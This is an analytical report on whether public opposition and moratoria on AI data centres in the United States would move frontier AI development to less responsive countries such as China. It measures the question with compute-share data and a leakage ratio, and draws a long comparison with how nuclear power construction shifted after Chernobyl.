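# Would Public Opposition to Advanced AI Shift Its Development to Countries Where Opposition Counts for Less?

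## What is the argument, and what would count as a shift?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, most of them American, do this work, using very large data centres that many people do not want near them. Others object to the technology itself because they fear for their jobs or think advanced AI could become dangerous. Both kinds of opposition reached US national politics in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium (a temporary official halt) on building AI data centres. Days after the November elections, the Republican senator Josh Hawley urged his party to take up a moratorium before it lost its majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

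Opponents of these measures usually argue that a restriction in one democracy would not stop frontier AI. They say the work would continue in countries where public opposition counts for less, or rivals there would take the lead. They nearly always name China. If they are right, voters who block a data centre at home lose influence over AI without making it any safer. Much of this is an empirical claim, but testing it takes some care because people use "shift" for quite different events.

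### What frontier AI needs, and where it is

Training and running a frontier model takes computing capacity, or compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Epoch AI (a research group that tracks the inputs to AI), found that the compute used for the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, estimated that world capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

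American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design most of these chips but do not make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the leading ones, and the fast memory used with them depends on SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, according to *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, an article about the same index in the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación. So even the country with the most compute cannot produce it alone.

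Chips then need buildings and electricity. A single leading cluster can hold 200,000 chips, cost more than $7 billion and need 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 homes, according to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. Those figures come from a 2025 analysis and age quickly, because the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The need for power and land also brings frontier AI into contact with the public, because substations need permits and have neighbours.

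Developers also need specialists and capital. The Next Web (2026), citing the AI Index, reported that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, with four-fifths of that fall in a single year. American private investment in AI is 23 times China's on the same index, but this ratio probably understates Chinese spending, much of which passes through state funds that private-capital databases miss.

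All this produces a set of weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. The weights are stored in a file, which anyone who holds it can copy to another country over a fast connection. Money moves almost as easily. Specialists need visas and a reason to go. Advanced chips fall under export controls, laws that require a government licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. A power station does not move at all. "Moving AI development" therefore means very different things depending on what has to move.

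The latest estimate of each country's share of AI compute, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs and production records. It puts 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute has risen from roughly 60% to 63% in 2022 to 2024, to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch's yearly breakdown as given in an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*. China received 18% of the chips over the whole period but under 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average.

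The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and the middle value of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. That estimate leaves out data centres abroad that Chinese customers use through the cloud, which Epoch notes American rules generally permit. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's separate data on AI clusters, advised treating the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. In May 2025, Epoch reported that China had 15% of world performance in the cluster data. The newer 10% figure uses a different method, based on imports, so the two figures do not show that China's share fell.

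The number of data centres is a worse guide than either, because a small server hall counts the same as a giant training cluster. The AI Index lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China. That puts Germany ahead of China, although the whole European Union has under 5% of the world's computing power, according to NDTV.

Ownership of AI compute is as concentrated as its location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Hyperscalers are the few companies that build and run the largest data centres. The developers with access to the most compute are also American: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI at about 1.7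 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the Stanford total, and Anthropic at probably over 1 million.

As that title suggests, most AI compute is used for things other than frontier development, so a country's share of all compute is only a rough stand-in for its share of frontier work. Dror Poleg uses a narrower measure in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. He adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch's database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Another narrower measure is the AI Index's count of notable models produced in 2025, which was 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea. China's share of notable models is much larger than its share of compute, which is one reason people disagree about how far behind it is.

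### Three events that people call a shift

The clearest case is *relocation*, in which a developer moves its headquarters, staff, models and control to another country. That country's government then has authority over the company. The original government can no longer inspect the company's models or summon its executives, and it loses the tax revenue and expertise.

*Offshore siting* is more modest. The developer stays where it is but builds or rents data centres abroad. For example, NDTV, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the Chinese company ByteDance uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner. ByteDance did this to get round American export limits, not to escape protesters at home, but offshore siting to avoid opposition would work the same way. Malaysia gains some leverage, since it could cut the power or change its rules, but Beijing keeps its control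 over ByteDance.

In a *relative shift*, development slows in one country while its rivals continue as before, so their share of the total rises even though no companies or chips move abroad. If the rivals were close behind, one of them can still take the lead.

A government worried about relocation would look at what keeps companies and their staff in the country. It could counter offshore siting by attaching conditions to chip exports or to the use of foreign data centres. Neither approach would address a relative shift, which the government could counter only by slowing the rival down or restricting less at home.

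### Pressure without a law

Opposition can slow AI even when no legislature passes a new law. Public pressure covers votes, protest, lawsuits, local permitting and polls, whenever they raise the cost of a project or lead to restrictions on it. A planning board can refuse a permit for a data centre under decades-old zoning rules. A lawsuit can delay construction until investors give up, and a company that expects to lose a local fight can withdraw its proposal before anyone votes.

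The Economist's *The AI backlash is only getting started* (2026), a leader of 26 June that Mint reprinted, put the value of the American projects that protests had stopped at nearly $100 billion. No national restriction was in force at the time. The commentator Daniel Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, gives $198 billion for the first half of the year, but his figure includes projects that opposition only delayed. A delayed project may still go ahead on the same site, so the larger figure is a weaker measure of lost capacity than it appears.

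Governments can also regulate without public pressure. The United States, for example, restricted chip exports to China for national security reasons.

Where a developer would go depends on what it wants to avoid. It may only need to move to the next county to get away from a hostile town, but avoiding a national law means going abroad. Choosing where to operate in order to fall under lighter rules is called regulatory arbitrage.

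### The argument in its strongest form

The argument does not depend on anyone packing up and leaving. At its strongest it is a chain of five claims:

1. Public pressure turns into restriction, by law or through blocked projects.
2. The restriction costs developers enough to change what they do.
3. Another country has the chips, power, specialists and capital to do the work, or to overtake.
4. That country's government is less responsive, meaning that it changes its decisions less when the public objects.
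5. Development there is worse, either for safety or for the balance of power between states.

The conclusion requires all five claims to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. The claims are not really independent, so 33% is not an estimate of the conclusion's probability, but the calculation is still a reason not to accept the conclusion just because each step sounds plausible.

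Politicians tend to state only the first and last steps of the argument. When the moratorium bill appeared in March 2026, the Democratic senator Mark Warner said that it "simply means China is going to move quicker", as Latin Times' *Democratic Sen. Takes Aim At Bill To Pause Building Of Data Centers* (2026) reported. Fox News' *Fetterman slams AI data center moratorium proposal as 'China First'* quotes his colleague John Fetterman, who wrote that "A moratorium is China First". President Trump's version is "Whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Mint's *America versus China*.

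The Economist warns in a leader that if America gives in to popular anger, it "could cede the global AI frontier" to "authoritarian China", along with the associated cyber and military capabilities. It argues that Europe and Canada, which it considers more cautious than America, risk losses they might never recover, because few countries have caught up with the first movers of the Industrial Revolution. But it also asks governments to "regulate hard" against AI-enabled cyber-attacks and bioterrorism, partly because this would weaken the case for banning AI indiscriminately.

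Two other versions are less specific. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) holds that slower innovation "will shift power and advantage elsewhere" but does not specify where or how. Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* warns that America could fall behind China if resistance prevents broad deployment, which concerns who uses AI rather than who builds it. A country could lead in one and trail in the other. Reason and Lacalle both cite nuclear power as the precedent, a comparison that needs checking against where reactors were built.

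None of these writers and politicians predicts that AI companies will relocate. Warner's words, taken literally, mean that Chinese development would speed up because American development slowed. The Economist and Lacalle describe a relative shift. Evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic could not realistically leave the United States would therefore not refute most of the published argument.

Many of those who make the argument also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces its use in American lobbying back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The investor Marc Andreessen later used it against AI safety regulation, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America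 must win "the AI War". Transformer acknowledges that some of these people are sincere. Their interests are a reason to check their claims, but don't show that the claims are false. The argument has also persuaded people who want to go slower. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", the idea his rivals endorsed was, in Mint's summary, to slow down just enough to stay ahead of Chinese AI.

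Each claim in the chain can fail for different reasons. Opposition may stay too diffuse to lead to restrictions. The Economist reported that in June 2026 around 40% of American voters wanted AI banned from most industries, yet Americans ranked AI only 29th of 39 election issues. The calls for a moratorium after the November elections suggest that this was changing, though they are still far from becoming law.

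Restrictions also vary widely in how much they constrain companies. A bill that Hawley co-sponsored in February 2026 would require data centres to have their own power source, so that other customers do not pay for them. Companies with hundreds of billions to spend can afford to comply with a rule like that. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would block the construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on the review of AI products before release, on workers' share of the gains, on electricity bills and the climate, and on local consent. Until then, companies could not add capacity inside the country, however much they were willing to spend.

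That contrast determines how far Lacalle's argument applies. He grants that America holds most of the world's compute but replies that in a race "the stock of capacity matters less than the rate of addition". China, he writes, can finish a 100-megawatt facility in under twelve months, against about 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Yet his own column puts the American share of newly acquired compute at 78%, so by his preferred measure the American lead was still widening in mid-2026. His point holds for a restriction severe enough to stop additions, as the moratorium would, but not for ordinary local opposition. He also concedes that China's binding constraint is access to advanced chips, and fast construction does not remove it. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

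The bill's sponsors would try to deny rivals AI hardware by prohibiting its export to countries without comparable rules. When asked about China at the bill's introduction, Sanders said that American and Chinese leaders should meet and agree on limits. His answer rejects the argument's implicit assumption that other governments will carry on developing AI regardless of what America does.

Ipsos polling in GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* (2026) found people in Asia and Latin America more likely to believe that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. A data centre that goes to a country where most people welcome it has gone where there is less opposition, which is different from going where the government is less responsive to opposition. Telling the two apart requires cases in which people abroad did object, and a record of what their government then did.

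The last claim contains two standards. Someone who cares mainly about safety may want less frontier development worldwide, or may want the most careful developers to do it. Someone who cares about the balance of power wants their own side ahead. Andreessen takes the second view, calling Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI." A restriction can succeed by the first standard and fail by the second, as simple arithmetic shows.

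### Measuring a shift: the leakage rate

Climate economists faced a similar problem when they asked whether a carbon tax in one country merely drives factories to another. They measure it with a ratio, and the same ratio works here:

leakage rate = increase in an activity elsewhere caused by a restriction ÷ reduction at home

Suppose home effort on frontier AI is 100 units of, say, compute or spending, and foreign effort is 20. The world total is 120, and the home share is 100/120, or 83%. A restriction then cuts home effort by 40 units, and 10 of these reappear abroad, so leakage is 10/40, or 25%. Home effort is now 60 and foreign effort is 30. The world total has fallen to 90, and the home share has fallen to 60/90, or 67%.

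Now suppose that none of the lost home effort reappears abroad, so leakage is zero. Foreign effort stays at 20 and the total falls to 80. The home share still drops by eight points, to 60/80, or 75%.

| | Home effort | Foreign effort | World total | Home share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 100 | 20 | 120 | 83% |
| After, with no leakage | 60 | 20 | 80 | 75% |
| After, with 25% leakage | 60 | 30 | 90 | 67% |
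| After, with 100% leakage | 60 | 60 | 120 | 50% |

A falling share therefore does not prove that any development moved. In the 25% case the share falls by about 17 points, and half of that fall would have happened without leakage. Someone concerned with the total amount of frontier development would consider the restriction a partial success, because it cut the world's total effort by a quarter. Someone concerned with the home country's lead would consider it a loss, even with zero leakage.

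The leakage rate can also be above 100% or below 0. If the restriction alarmed or encouraged a rival government so much that it added 50 units, leakage would be 125% and the world total would rise to 130. If foreign developers depended on American models and research, or if their governments copied the restriction, foreign effort might drop from 20 to 16. Leakage would then be minus 10%, and the home share would be 79%, higher than with no leakage. Research on regulatory competition, which studies whether governments undercut each other's rules or adopt them, is largely about whether to expect positive or negative leakage.

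The result also depends on whether one measures where the machines are or who controls them. Say the 10 units abroad are data centres that a home developer has built in the Gulf. By location, leakage is 25% and the home share is 67%, as before. By control, home effort has fallen by only 30 units, leakage is zero because no foreign developer has gained anything, and the home share is 70/90, or 78%. Figures on chip imports measure location and figures on chip ownership measure control, so a writer who uses whichever is available can make offshore siting look either serious or nearly harmless.

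In practice, the hardest part of the definition to apply is the word "caused". If foreign effort was going to grow from 20 to 30 anyway, because a rival state had already ordered the chips, true leakage is zero. But after the restriction an observer would still see home effort at 60, foreign effort at 30 and a home share of 67%, the same numbers as in the 25% case. Part of the decline in home share would also have happened without the restriction, since the share would have fallen to 100/130, or 77%. With world compute more than tripling every year, nearly every country's capacity is rising regardless of what voters in rival countries do, so a simple before-and-after comparison will find "leakage" almost everywhere.

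It can also mislead in the opposite direction. By Lacalle's figures, local opposition blocked or delayed $198 billion of projects in the same six months that the American share of new compute rose to 78%. The rise does not show that the opposition had no effect. If a large American site takes about two years to build, the projects that fell through in early 2026 would have received most of their chips in 2028, so their absence will not appear in the country shares until then.

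## Did public opposition push nuclear power towards less democratic countries?

Reason and Lacalle both cite nuclear power as the precedent for what restrictions would do to AI. From the 1970s on, voters and protesters in several rich democracies turned against nuclear power. Reactors take so long to build, and last so long, that decisions from the 1970s still affect how many there are today. Most new reactors are now built in China or supplied by Russia. It is harder to show that the opposition caused this change. The argument holds only if less democratic countries built more reactors than they would have if the democracies had kept building them.

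### Where the reactors are

Democracies built the first large fleets. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, count 294 of the world's 363 reactors in democracies in 1985, the year before the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The United States had 90, France 43 and Britain 38. Most countries with nuclear power began work on their first large plant between 1960 and 1980. Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, report that only China, Pakistan and Romania connected their first large plant to the grid from 1990 to 2010.

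The fullest count for recent years is the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an annual survey by analysts who are mostly critical of nuclear power. Its latest edition came out on 29 September (nuclear-news, *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out*, 2026). The last three rows of the table take its figures from a summary in LB.ua's *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія* (2026), a Ukrainian article whose title translates as "There is no nuclear renaissance, only China and Russia".

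| What the count covers | World total | Notable part |
|---|---|---|
| Operating reactors, 1985 | 363 | 294 in democracies |
| Reactors opened, 2006–2025 | 104 | 53 in China |
| Construction starts, 2020–2025 | 52 | 51 by the Chinese or Russian industry |
| Under construction, mid-2026 | 73 | 37 in China; 29 with Russian technology, 22 of them outside Russia |

The Chinese and Russian figures in the last row overlap because Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, also builds in China. Over the twenty years in the second row, owners closed 106 reactors, none of them in China. The rest of the world therefore ended the period with 55 fewer reactors.

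Sources that disagree about the merits of nuclear power agree on this pattern. The *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), from the intergovernmental International Energy Agency, reports that 94% of the reactors started in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. For 2025, it counts ten starts, the *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) from the industry's World Nuclear Association counts eleven, and the Status Report counts twelve, but all three put nine of them in China.

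Half of the 78 gigawatts of nuclear capacity under construction is in China, according to the IEA. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Slovakia together have 9.5 gigawatts and India has about 5, so these five democracies have about 19% of the total. This figure leaves out some smaller builders, and it measures capacity under construction, while the 1985 figure counts operating reactors. These differences are far too small to explain the fall from 81%.

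China's lead in reactors is also weaker evidence about nuclear power than it seems, because China builds a lot of every kind of generating capacity. It added 2.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2025 and an estimated 275 gigawatts of solar in the first eleven months of that year, according to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*. The nuclear share of Chinese electricity peaked at 5% in 2021 and then fell for four years in a row.

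### What happened after Chernobyl

Chernobyl is a useful test because it frightened people in many countries at once. In Finland, one of the few places with polls from the time, the share of people with a positive opinion of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22%, and the negative share rose from 32% to 44%. If democratic governments respond more to public fear than less democratic ones do, they should have cut back more on nuclear power.

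Makarin and colleagues checked this with data on the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant. They classed 15 as democracies based on 1985 scores from Polity IV, a dataset of political regime ratings. They then compared the yearly change in a country's number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl, adjusting for each country's average.

In the simplest version of the analysis, growth fell by 0.70 reactors per country per year in the democracies and rose by 0.01 in the other 19 countries, a change indistinguishable from zero. When the analysis also allowed for income per person, growth fell by 1.19 in the democracies and 0.28 in the other countries. When it allowed each country its own long-run trend, the falls were 1.01 in the democracies and 0.30 in the other countries.

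So the democracies did cut back more. But the same figures count against the idea that reactors went elsewhere, because growth in the less democratic countries did not rise. Multiplying each estimate by the number of countries in its group gives a rough leakage rate:

| Version of the estimate | Change in 15 democracies (reactors a year) | Change in 19 other countries (reactors a year) | Implied leakage |
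|---|---|---|---|
| Country averages only | −10.4 | +0.2 | 2% |
| Allowing for income | −17.8 | −5.3 | −30% |
| Allowing for country trends | −15.1 | −5.6 | −37% |

The negative rates do not show that the retreat in the democracies discouraged the other countries from building. Chernobyl alarmed both groups directly, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc's economies a few years later stopped much construction, which could hide an increase in China. Still, if reactors moved, construction must have increased somewhere outside the democracies, and in these figures the increase is at most 2% of the democracies' loss.

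The study, which its authors call preliminary, has other weaknesses. It compares the years before 1986 with the years after, so its estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed at about that time. For example, the oil price collapsed in 1986, which made nuclear power less attractive as a substitute. The study also classifies countries by their 1985 scores throughout. It counts South Korea and Taiwan as non-democracies, although both became democracies within about a decade. For this question, that misclassifies every reactor South Korea opened as a democracy.

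Another problem is that the study counts reactors in operation. A sudden drop in openings after 1986 could reflect delays and cancellations, but not decisions against starting new reactors, because a reactor that opened in 1988 had usually been under construction since the 1970s. An earlier abstract from the same project, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the decline to longer construction delays in democracies.

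The paper attributes this to public fear and to the fossil fuel companies and coal unions that used it. Members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil fuel donors voted against nuclear power more often, but only after Chernobyl. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but not more likely to speak about other safety issues. A change in public opinion may therefore have little effect on a technology unless a well-funded competitor gains from restricting it.

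### Does democracy explain who builds?

*Democratic quality and nuclear power* (Neumann, Sorge and colleagues, 2020) used data on 166 countries from 1960 to 2017 to model statistically whether a country has no nuclear power, introduces it or keeps it. It found that less democratic countries were more likely to introduce nuclear power. Brutschin and colleagues describe the same study as finding that democracy reduced the chance of building a first plant but not of building later ones.

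Brutschin and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this result, which would support the argument if it held up. First, Neumann's team did not control for membership of Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc. The Soviet Union supplied reactors to its East European allies, which were dictatorships, so the effect of an alliance could look like an effect of regime type. Second, the world became more democratic over the same decades in which nuclear power ran out of suitable new markets, so the two trends would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

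Their own study covers the years 1950 to 2018 and 79 countries that had a large enough grid for nuclear power and some stated interest in it. For each year, it estimates the odds that a country connects its first sizeable reactor to the grid. Strong growth in electricity demand, more than 2 terawatt-hours a year, multiplied the odds more than tenfold. Heavy dependence on imported fuel tripled them, and a much larger economy doubled them. Opening the electricity market to competition cut them by about half. Democracy had no statistically significant effect after controlling for these factors, and nuclear accidents had only a minor effect.

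Fuhrmann (2012), in *Splitting Atoms*, studied 129 countries between 1965 and 2000 and similarly concluded that countries build reactors mainly to meet growing energy needs and make their supply more secure. But according to Brutschin and colleagues, he also found that the accidents at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania in 1979, and at Chernobyl affected construction. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, studied capacity under construction in 31 countries and also found that Chernobyl reduced new building worldwide.

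These results conflict less than they appear to, because deciding to build a first reactor is different from deciding to add to an existing fleet. Brutschin's team looked only at first reactors, so their study cannot explain why the United States or Germany stopped building, as they acknowledge. Makarin's team measured the cutback in countries that already had nuclear power. The literature that Brutschin's team reviewed includes one study finding that democracy speeds up construction, one finding that it slows construction down, and one finding no effect.

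Growth in electricity demand explains much of where nuclear power is expanding, even without public opposition. Society for Risk Analysis' *How Many Countries Are Ready for Nuclear-Powered Electricity?* describes a study of 126 countries in which more than 80% of the potential growth in demand for low-carbon electricity is projected to be in Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. Many of the countries there may lack the institutions or the economic strength to run reactors safely, according to the study. If new demand is mostly in countries with weak institutions, new reactors will be there too, regardless of how voters in countries like Germany feel about nuclear power.

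### Cost, finance and timing

Nuclear plants in rich democracies have become extremely expensive. Makarin and colleagues cite two reactors in Georgia whose estimated cost rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and two in South Carolina that the utilities abandoned half-built in 2017. Recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each. If cost is the real obstacle, rich democracies might have decided against new plants even without protests.

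Quiggin (2026), in *The state of nuclear power in 2026*, offers evidence that cost limits nuclear construction more than public opposition does. In 2023 more than twenty countries, led by the United States, Britain and France, promised to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. By mid-2026, he writes, that promise had led to one final investment decision, for two reactors at Sizewell in England. These governments want reactors but are not getting them, so current opposition cannot be the main obstacle.

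Past opposition could be one reason nuclear plants are expensive today. An industry that builds nothing for thirty years loses its welders, suppliers and experienced project managers, so the next plant costs more. Opposition can also raise costs directly. A regulator responding to public worry may add safety requirements when a plant is half finished, and completed work then has to be torn out. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants cost more and take longer to build where local governments have more power, especially in strongly democratic countries. Within the United States, local political conditions were associated with the cost and duration of nuclear projects but not of coal projects, as one would expect if people fear nuclear plants more than coal plants. Cost and opposition therefore overlap as explanations, and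 a study that controls for cost would remove part of the effect of opposition.

The American halt in new reactors began before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the accidents usually used to explain it. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, dates the long gap in American construction from 1978, when work started at the Shearon Harris plant. The next American reactor to be both started and finished was Vogtle 3 in Georgia, which took from 2013 to 2023. The Atomic Energy Commission had already lowered its forecast in 1973, though it still predicted that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. Nuclear power has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Reactor orders peaked around 1973, and utilities later cancelled nearly all the reactors they ordered after that, as growth in electricity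 use slowed and borrowing became expensive.

This means the accidents can't have caused the first American decline, but opposition could have, because American environmental groups had begun to lobby against nuclear power in the mid-1970s. The *Global Energy Assessment* attributes the end of rapid growth to both the accidents and high capital costs, an explanation that fits the evidence fairly well.

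State finance is the other large difference between countries. A private investor in a competitive electricity market has to bear ten years of construction risk and then sell power at the market price. A state company does not, which is probably why market competition lowers the odds so sharply in the study of 79 countries. Democracies can choose state finance too. France plans to cover 60% of the cost of its next six reactors with a public loan, according to Infodujour's *Nucléaire* (2026). Even so, the estimated cost of those reactors has risen by 41% since 2021, to €72.8 billion, and the first will not open until 2038.

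### Countries that built and countries that stopped

France, South Korea and India have kept building or planning reactors, while Austria, Germany and Italy gave them up. All six are democracies now, so democracy alone cannot explain the difference.

France gets 68% of its electricity from nuclear power, the highest share in the world. Several political scientists have argued that its centralised government could build reactors against citizens' wishes more easily than decentralised governments such as the American one. In this report's terms, France was a democracy with low responsiveness on nuclear power. South Korea and India had the rapid growth in demand that predicts reactor building elsewhere. India is also a democracy that has kept building reactors, though slowly. Its Rajasthan 7 reactor, which opened in 2025, took 163 months to build, while China's Zhangzhou 2 took 62, according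 to the World Nuclear Association.

Austria and Italy held referendums on nuclear power. In 1978, Austrian voters stopped a finished plant at Zwentendorf from opening. Italy's vote in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, led it to close its existing plants and prohibit new ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). These votes are stronger evidence of the power of public opposition than a lack of new construction would be. The owners had already paid to build the plants, so high building costs cannot explain the decisions not to run them.

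Electricity demand partly explains the German case. Japan expanded nuclear power in the 1990s and Germany did not, a difference that research cited by Brutschin's team attributes to Japan's faster growth in electricity use. Flat demand does not explain why Germany later closed working reactors, the last in 2023. Politics still mattered in 2025, when seven reactors closed worldwide. The World Nuclear Association attributes four of those closures, three in Belgium and one in Taiwan, to political decisions.

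The clearest evidence that political openness matters comes from places that changed their form of government while their geography and grid stayed the same. Lovering writes in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that Taiwan expanded nuclear power rapidly in the 1970s and 1980s under authoritarian rule, when local opposition had little influence. Taiwan phased out nuclear power after becoming a democracy and closed its last reactor in May 2025, though the government has since taken steps that could reverse the phase-out. In Soviet Ukraine, anti-nuclear campaigners backed candidates in the newly allowed elections of 1990, and parliament then declared a five-year moratorium on new plants, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*.

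South Korea also built its first reactors under authoritarian rule, but it kept building them after becoming a democracy and now sells them abroad. Ukraine's restrictions did not last, and it now gets about half of its electricity from nuclear power. Elections sometimes let opponents of nuclear power win, but authoritarian rule does not fully protect nuclear projects from opposition, since protests have stopped some in China.

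After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, Japan lowered its target for nuclear power from 50% of its electricity to about 20% by 2030, while China planned to raise nuclear power's share of its electricity from 3% to between 8% and 10% by the 2030s, according to the Pulitzer Center. China needed the power for its own growing economy, and its reactors could not supply Japan, so these changes don't show that nuclear power moved from one country to the other.

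### Stopped, moved or overtaken

Reactors did not move abroad mainly because electricity is hard to ship. When a country closes its steel mills, it can import steel, and the foreign mills that supply it grow, which is how carbon leakage works. Germany still needed electricity from nearby after it shut about half of its nuclear plants following Fukushima. Coal and gas plants, mostly in the same region, replaced the lost output. The resulting air pollution imposed a social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, according to a 2022 study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that Makarin and colleagues cite.

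Makarin's team also note that, with few new plants opening after Chernobyl, owners in democracies ran old reactors past their planned retirement instead of replacing them. Incident reports suggest that such reactors have more accidents, so opposition to new construction may have made the remaining fleet less safe. The team could not measure the accidents that the unbuilt reactors would have caused, so the net effect on safety is unknown.

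Nuclear power is mainly a case of what the previous section called relative shift. The democracies slowed down, China later sped up for its own reasons, and China's share rose. Nothing here resembles relocation, and the evidence for any kind of leakage in domestic construction is weak.

The argument is stronger for exports. Before 1998, almost every country new to nuclear power got its equipment from the Soviet Union or five democracies: the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Germany. Today the Russian industry is building the first reactors in Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye. As orders at home dwindled, Western suppliers lost the steady work that keeps an industry capable, while Russia's full order book left it better placed to win customers abroad. Each sale also ties the buyer to one supplier for fuel and servicing for decades.

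It is unclear how much public opposition contributed to this. In *Nuclear Power Worldwide*, Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues (2020) found that potential newcomers to nuclear power tend to be less democratic, but they identify exporters' geopolitical interests as the dominant force on the supply side. Russia wanted influence in Egypt and Turkey and was willing to lend money to get it. A healthier American nuclear industry might have competed for these reactor orders, but it probably would not have offered the same terms.

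Democracies are also still in the market. South Korea built the first reactors in the United Arab Emirates, and in 2025 France's EDF was still one of the three companies with the largest shares of the world's nuclear construction, along with Rosatom and China National Nuclear Corporation, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). Russia is the leading exporter, but LB.ua notes that its nuclear industry still buys Western equipment and components.

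### Moving research abroad

Frontier AI is mostly research and development, so TerraPower, an American company that Bill Gates helped to found, is a closer nuclear parallel than power stations are. It had designed a new kind of reactor that would run largely on depleted uranium, and in 2015 it agreed to develop the design with the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation. They planned to build the first one in China, where the government was ready to support an untested design and new plants were going up every year.

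In October 2018 the US government tightened its rules on exporting civil nuclear technology to China because it feared the technology would be diverted to military use. TerraPower gave up the project. Gates wrote at the end of that year that US policy changes had made the project unlikely. The company is now building a plant of a different design in Kemmerer, Wyoming, with federal money.

TerraPower planned to build its demonstration plant in China while keeping its headquarters, staff and control in the United States, though the project would have transferred a lot of knowledge abroad. The main attraction was Chinese state support, and there is little sign that American protesters drove the company out. The case shows that a government can stop such a move with a licensing rule, without restricting the company's operations at home. American controls on AI chips use the same kind of power.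 The case also shows that domestic subsidies can bring a project back, but a country that wanted to ban the technology would not offer them.

AI Impacts argues more broadly that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes such a cluster, the work typically doesn't just move to another country. It adds that countries that flout international rules or norms seldom attract innovation. The essay's author says that his intuition differs strongly from other people's, and he offers the history only as enough to make it plausible.

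American regulation made new nuclear plants uneconomic in the United States, and progress in reactor design seems to have slowed everywhere. Countries building reactors today still use types developed before 1970. If the field had simply moved to China or Russia, it should have produced a generation of original designs there by now.

Two Chinese reactors described in the essay's footnotes complicate its account, because both use technologies that America and Germany invented and dropped decades earlier. One is an experimental molten-salt reactor, which uses liquid salt instead of solid fuel rods. Its design follows one that ran at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. The other is a pebble-bed reactor, which holds its fuel in thousands of small balls and began producing power in 2021. It descends from a German demonstration plant that closed in 1988. According to the IEA, the only small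 modular reactors in operation are one in China and a marine one in Russia. A country that stops developing a technology can therefore lose the lead in turning an old invention into a working product, even if its rivals don't take over the inventing.

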